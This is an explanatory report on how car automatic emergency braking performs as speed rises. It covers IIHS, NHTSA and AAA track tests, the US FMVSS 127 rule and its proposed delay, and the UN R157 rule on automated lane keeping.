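At higher speeds, the detector must recognise objects from farther away. A car 27.0 m away appears about a third as wide in the camera image as one 8.8 m away, and covers about a ninth of the area. Honda raised this problem in its comments to NHTSA. At long range, an object's measured position is less accurate and small errors in combining camera and radar data matter more, so the system may mistake a car in the next lane for one in its own. A detector trained mostly on nearby cars would face an input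 shift at higher speeds, even though it never receives the vehicle's own speed.

Braking earlier also increases the risk of braking unnecessarily. Moving 2 m sideways at 5 m/s² takes about 0.9 seconds at any speed. At 100 km/h the system has to brake 2.0 seconds before impact, which is more than a second before the driver would have to start steering to avoid the object. Bosch, a supplier of these systems, told NHTSA that at speeds above about 30 km/h, a driver can still avoid a collision by steering after it is too late to avoid it by braking.

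### A test that every car passed

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US non-profit funded by insurers, began rating emergency braking in 2013. An engineer drove each car towards a stationary dummy car at 12 and 25 mph (20 and 40 km/h). According to IIHS (2022), the aim was to get working systems into cars, and research tests had shown that the systems that did best at these speeds also did best at higher ones.

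That evidence supported using the low-speed test to rank cars, but it did not show that the best cars could stop from higher speeds. The ranking also became less useful as the systems improved. About 85% of the 2022 models that IIHS had rated by May of that year earned the top rating, and by the end of the year every tested vehicle did, so the test could no longer show which car would do best at 45 mph.

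David Kidd of IIHS examined how well the test matched real crashes. US crash databases do not record travel speeds, so he used the road's speed limit instead. He checked this substitution against data recorders from crashed cars, which showed that the striking vehicles had travelled on average 2 mph below the limit. Only about 3% of police-reported rear-end crashes resembled the test and happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less. A test at 45 mph would be relevant to 43% of police-reported rear-end crashes but only 12% of fatal ones, because nearly 70% of the fatal crashes happened where the limit was 55 mph or higher.

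The systems clearly worked beyond the tested speeds. Earlier IIHS research had found that emergency braking reduced police-reported rear-end crashes by 50%. The 3% of crashes that resembled the test could account for only a small part of that reduction, so most of it must have come from other situations, many of them at higher speeds. However, the benefit was smaller on roads with limits of 70 mph or more, and these averages did not show how any particular car would perform.

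### Three speeds and three targets

The replacement test uses speeds of 31, 37 and 43 mph (50, 60 and 70 km/h). IIHS also added a dummy motorcycle and a real semitrailer, because the struck vehicle was a motorcycle or a larger truck in more than 40% of fatal rear-end crashes. The car and motorcycle targets stand in the centre of the lane or to one side, and IIHS uses them to test both warnings and braking. With the trailer, it tests only the warning, and the driver steers away.

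Braking accounts for two-thirds of the maximum score and warnings for one-third. A warning earns points if it comes at least 2.1 seconds before the projected impact. If the car brakes at 7 m/s², a warning at the 2.1-second limit leaves the driver 1.1 seconds to react at 50 km/h but only 0.7 seconds at 70 km/h.

IIHS published the first ratings in April 2024 (IIHS, 2024). *Automakers make big strides in front crash prevention* (IIHS, 2025) and the awards announcement (IIHS, 2026) covered larger groups of vehicles.

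| Published | Vehicles | Rated good or acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 10 small SUVs | 3 (30%) |
| February 2025 | 30 vehicles of many types | 22 (73%) |
| March 2026 | 85 vehicles from model year 2025 | over 70% |
| March 2026 | 2026 models tested so far | over 77% |

Nearly all of the increase came between the first two groups. The first contained only small SUVs, while the second included luxury cars, large SUVs and a pickup. Chance alone would produce a difference of this size only about 2% of the time, but IIHS did not choose the vehicles at random. The Subaru Forester is the only model in both groups, and it earned a good rating each time, so the results do not show any model improving.

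The Hyundai Tucson was rated marginal in April 2024, but by March 2026 it had won an award that requires a rating of at least acceptable.

The overall rating also combines the effects of speed and target, because IIHS changed both when it replaced the old test, but results from individual runs can separate them. The Ford Escape avoided both the car and the motorcycle at 31 mph but slowed only modestly at higher speeds, so its problem was mainly speed. The Chevrolet Equinox barely slowed for the motorcycle at any speed. The Honda CR-V had difficulty only when the harder target was combined with the highest speed. It stopped or nearly stopped for the car at all three speeds and for the motorcycle at 31 and 37 mph, but it did not slow consistently for the motorcycle at 43 mph.

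In the February 2025 group, motorcycles remained the most common problem. None of the systems rated acceptable prevented a collision with the motorcycle in the 43 mph test, and some of those cars hit it at more than 25 mph.

Some of the cars with the weakest automatic braking never undergo the faster tests. Under IIHS's *Vehicle-to-Vehicle Front Crash Prevention 2.0 Test Protocol* (2025), testers run each condition three times and raise the speed only if the car has slowed by an average of at least 39 km/h. An average impact speed from the 70 km/h runs would therefore include only the better cars and make the whole fleet look safer than it is.

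### Raising only the speed

NHTSA's 2024 rule includes a test that better isolates the effect of speed. The agency drove six cars from model years 2023 and 2024 towards the same stationary dummy car in daylight, without touching the brakes. Each cell shows how many runs ended in contact and at what speed. NHTSA usually stopped testing a car after repeated or severe contacts.

| Car | From 50 km/h | From 60 km/h | From 70 km/h | From 80 km/h |
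|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota Corolla Hybrid | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Mazda CX-90 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 3, at 21–22 km/h | not tested |
| Hyundai Ioniq 5 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 3, at 1–3 km/h | not tested | not tested |
| Ford F-150 Lightning | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5, at 11–17 km/h | not tested | not tested |
| Nissan Pathfinder | 0 of 5 | 1 of 1, at 35 km/h | not tested | not tested |
| BMW iX | 1 of 5, at 49 km/h | not tested | not tested | not tested |

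Four of the six cars avoided every contact at 50 km/h but hit the target at 60 or 70 km/h. The target, track and car were the same, so most of this change must come from speed. The Toyota's results show that an ordinary car can stop from 80 km/h in this test, although a heavy pickup such as the Ford may need more distance.

The Hyundai had almost stopped when it hit the target, while the Nissan hit it at 34.9 km/h. In that run, which started at 60 km/h, the Nissan lost about 5% less kinetic energy than in a complete stop from 50 km/h. Its brakes could evidently have removed more energy, so it must have braked too late or too gently. This suggests that the detector or the braking rules caused the failure, though the evidence is a single run.

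The BMW also hit the target once from 10 km/h and twice from 40 km/h, each time with almost no loss of speed. These runs used the lowest setting for regenerative braking, in which the electric motor slows the car. At the highest setting, the BMW avoided the target in all 30 runs at speeds from 10 to 80 km/h. Its sporadic failures therefore do not show a speed above which the system stops working, and a test at only one setting would have been misleading.

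NHTSA also tested the cars behind a slowly moving target. In principle, a car travelling at 70 km/h behind one at 20 km/h needs to lose the same 50 km/h, in the same gap, as a car approaching a stationary target at 50 km/h. At these speeds, the Nissan avoided the stationary target in all five runs but hit the moving one in three of four. The Hyundai avoided a target moving at 20 km/h in all five runs from 80 km/h but hit the stationary one from 60 km/h. A tester who raises the speed should therefore report both the car's own speed and its closing speed.

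### AAA's tests at 30 to 55 mph

The US motoring association AAA has also tested emergency braking at several speeds. Streetsblog USA's *Study* reports AAA's 2022 results for a Chevrolet, a Ford, a Honda and a Toyota. At 30 mph the cars avoided a stationary target in 17 of 20 runs and slowed by an average of 86% before impact in the other three. At 40 mph they avoided it in only about 30% of runs. They prevented no collisions in tests with crossing or turning vehicles.

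Two years later, AAA compared old and new versions of the same models. *Out with the Old (Automatic Emergency Braking), In with the New* (AAA, 2024) reports that the 2024 versions avoided every collision at 12, 25 and 35 mph, while the 2017–2018 versions avoided 51%. When AAA raised the speed to 45 mph, three of four vehicles avoided a collision. None of those three did so at 55 mph.

Stopping from 55 mph takes about 50% more braking distance than stopping from 45 mph, so the sudden change is not surprising. The sample is also very small. If 60% of the models that can stop from 45 mph could also stop from 55 mph, three chosen at random would all fail about 6% of the time. AAA Oregon/Idaho lists only three pairs of cars (Jeep Cherokee, Nissan Rogue and Subaru Outback), although the results at 45 mph are for four vehicles.

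The comparison of old and new versions is better evidence of progress than the early IIHS ratings because it uses the same models. AAA also tested each pair on the same day, which limits differences in weather and track conditions. The apparent gain between AAA's 2022 and 2024 tests, from about 30% of runs at 40 mph to three of four vehicles at 45 mph, is less reliable because the two tests used different brands.

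### Better braking or tuning to the test

Manufacturers have good reason to design for the IIHS test, because since 2026 a car has needed a rating of at least acceptable to win Top Safety Pick+, the higher of the institute's two awards. They also know the test conditions in advance, since the public protocol specifies the three speeds, dry asphalt, daylight, a stationary target and the make of each dummy. There is therefore a risk that they tune their systems to these conditions, which would then no longer be held out.

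However a system is tuned, it still has to stop the car from 43 mph, and one that brakes in time at 37 and 43 mph will probably do so at 40. The results for the Tucson, AAA's matched pairs and the Nissan Pathfinder are also consistent with a real improvement. The 2023 Pathfinder hit NHTSA's target at 35 km/h, but in March 2026 the model was among the winners of the higher award, which required at least an acceptable rating in the IIHS test.

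Tuning a system to the appearance of the test target is a greater concern than tuning it to the test speeds. A detector could learn to recognise a particular dummy motorcycle without becoming equally good at recognising real ones. AAA's tests do not rule this out for cars, because AAA and IIHS use the same dummy car, the Soft Car 360. To check for tuning, testers could use unannounced speeds, unfamiliar targets and different positions in the lane. They could also compare insurance claims for the same models before and after their ratings improved, grouped by speed limit.

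Results from above the IIHS speed range are less encouraging. In November 2026, NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* reported that 2025 models in preliminary tests had difficulty consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. More than 70% of the 2025 models in the IIHS test were rated good or acceptable, but that test stops at 43 mph and takes place in daylight. The IIHS gains suggest real progress at moderate speeds, with little evidence yet that it extends to highway speeds.

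### The US standard up to 62 and 90 mph

NHTSA's rule created Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), which covers new cars and light trucks. Its requirements depend on speed:

| Situation | Speed | What the car must do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead, driver does not brake | Up to 80 km/h (50 mph) | Avoid contact | Track tests |
| Vehicle ahead, driver brakes too gently | Up to 100 km/h (62 mph) | Avoid contact | Track tests |
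| Vehicle ahead, collision imminent | Up to 145 km/h (90 mph) | Brake automatically | No track test above 100 km/h |
| Pedestrian ahead, collision imminent | Up to 73 km/h (45 mph) | Brake automatically | Track tests up to 65 km/h |

The track tests include runs toward stationary, slower and braking vehicles. At their normal settings, none of the six cars NHTSA tested avoided contact in all of these runs. Even the Toyota touched a braking vehicle in three of five runs at 80 km/h, though at no more than about 5 km/h.

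The standard also includes two tests for false alarms, because a system could pass the contact tests by braking for almost anything. In one, the car drives over a steel plate in the road, and in the other, it passes between two parked cars. It must not brake hard in either test.

Between 100 and 145 km/h, the standard requires the system to brake but sets no minimum reduction in speed. A car has about twice as much kinetic energy at 145 km/h as at 100 km/h, so passing the fastest track test does not show that it would avoid a collision at 145 km/h. NHTSA considered track tests at these speeds impracticable. In comments on the proposed rule, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, warned that untested capabilities remain "only presumed". The main industry group objected that manufacturers cannot know how to comply with a performance requirement that has no defined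 test.

Both objections concern the same gap. The requirement usefully prevents manufacturers from switching the system off at 101 km/h, but it provides almost no evidence of how well the system works at that speed. Tests on a few selected cars, or simulations checked against track results, could provide some.

Manufacturers do not have to comply yet. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports that NHTSA left the standard largely unchanged after industry petitions in 2024. An industry group sued in January 2025, and the court put the case on hold the following month. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. Its announcement uses the word "extends", but the change is still a proposal. In December, IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) confirmed that the regulation still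 requires compliance by 2029.

NHTSA justifies the delay by saying the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". It has asked for data on whether the requirements are practicable, how often systems brake without cause, and what risks unexpected braking creates. These data matter because published track tests mostly measure missed braking, and the risk of false braking also grows with speed.

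Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary. The group points out that manufacturers had more than five years to prepare and that 90% of new cars already have some form of emergency braking. The 90% figure is weak evidence about highway speeds, because a system qualified under the industry's voluntary commitment if it slowed the car by 10 mph in one test at 12 or 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. The Toyota's results are a better argument against delay, since they show that in 2023 an ordinary car could already stop for a stationary vehicle from 50 mph.

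### Automated lane keeping up to 130 km/h

UN Regulation 157 covers a different function, in which the car steers and brakes itself on a highway. The original version took effect in January 2021 and allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*. In June 2022 the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted an amendment that raised the limit to 130 km/h. Driving Vision News reports that the higher limit applies only in certain traffic environments.

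With a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 7 m/s², a car needs about 28 m to stop from 60 km/h and 111 m from 130 km/h. The traffic also differs, because a system limited to 60 km/h is useful on a highway mainly in congestion, while one that drives at 130 km/h has to handle flowing traffic. The amendment also permits automated lane changes, so researchers cannot use experience with the original systems to isolate the effect of higher speed.

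The amendment therefore does more than raise the speed limit. GlobalAutoRegs (2022) lists provisions for lane changes, responding to emergency vehicles and minimal-risk manoeuvres, which bring the car to a safe state if normal driving cannot continue. The amendment also introduces data collection requirements. According to Future Transport News' *UN regulation increases automated driving speed limit to 130km/h*, the car must record when the system is activated and when it starts a lane change.

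These records can help investigators establish whether the system was driving before a crash. To estimate how safety changes with speed, they would also need the distance driven at each speed, including on trips without a crash. Ten crashes in one million kilometres at 120 km/h is a crash rate one hundred times higher than ten crashes in one hundred million kilometres at that speed.
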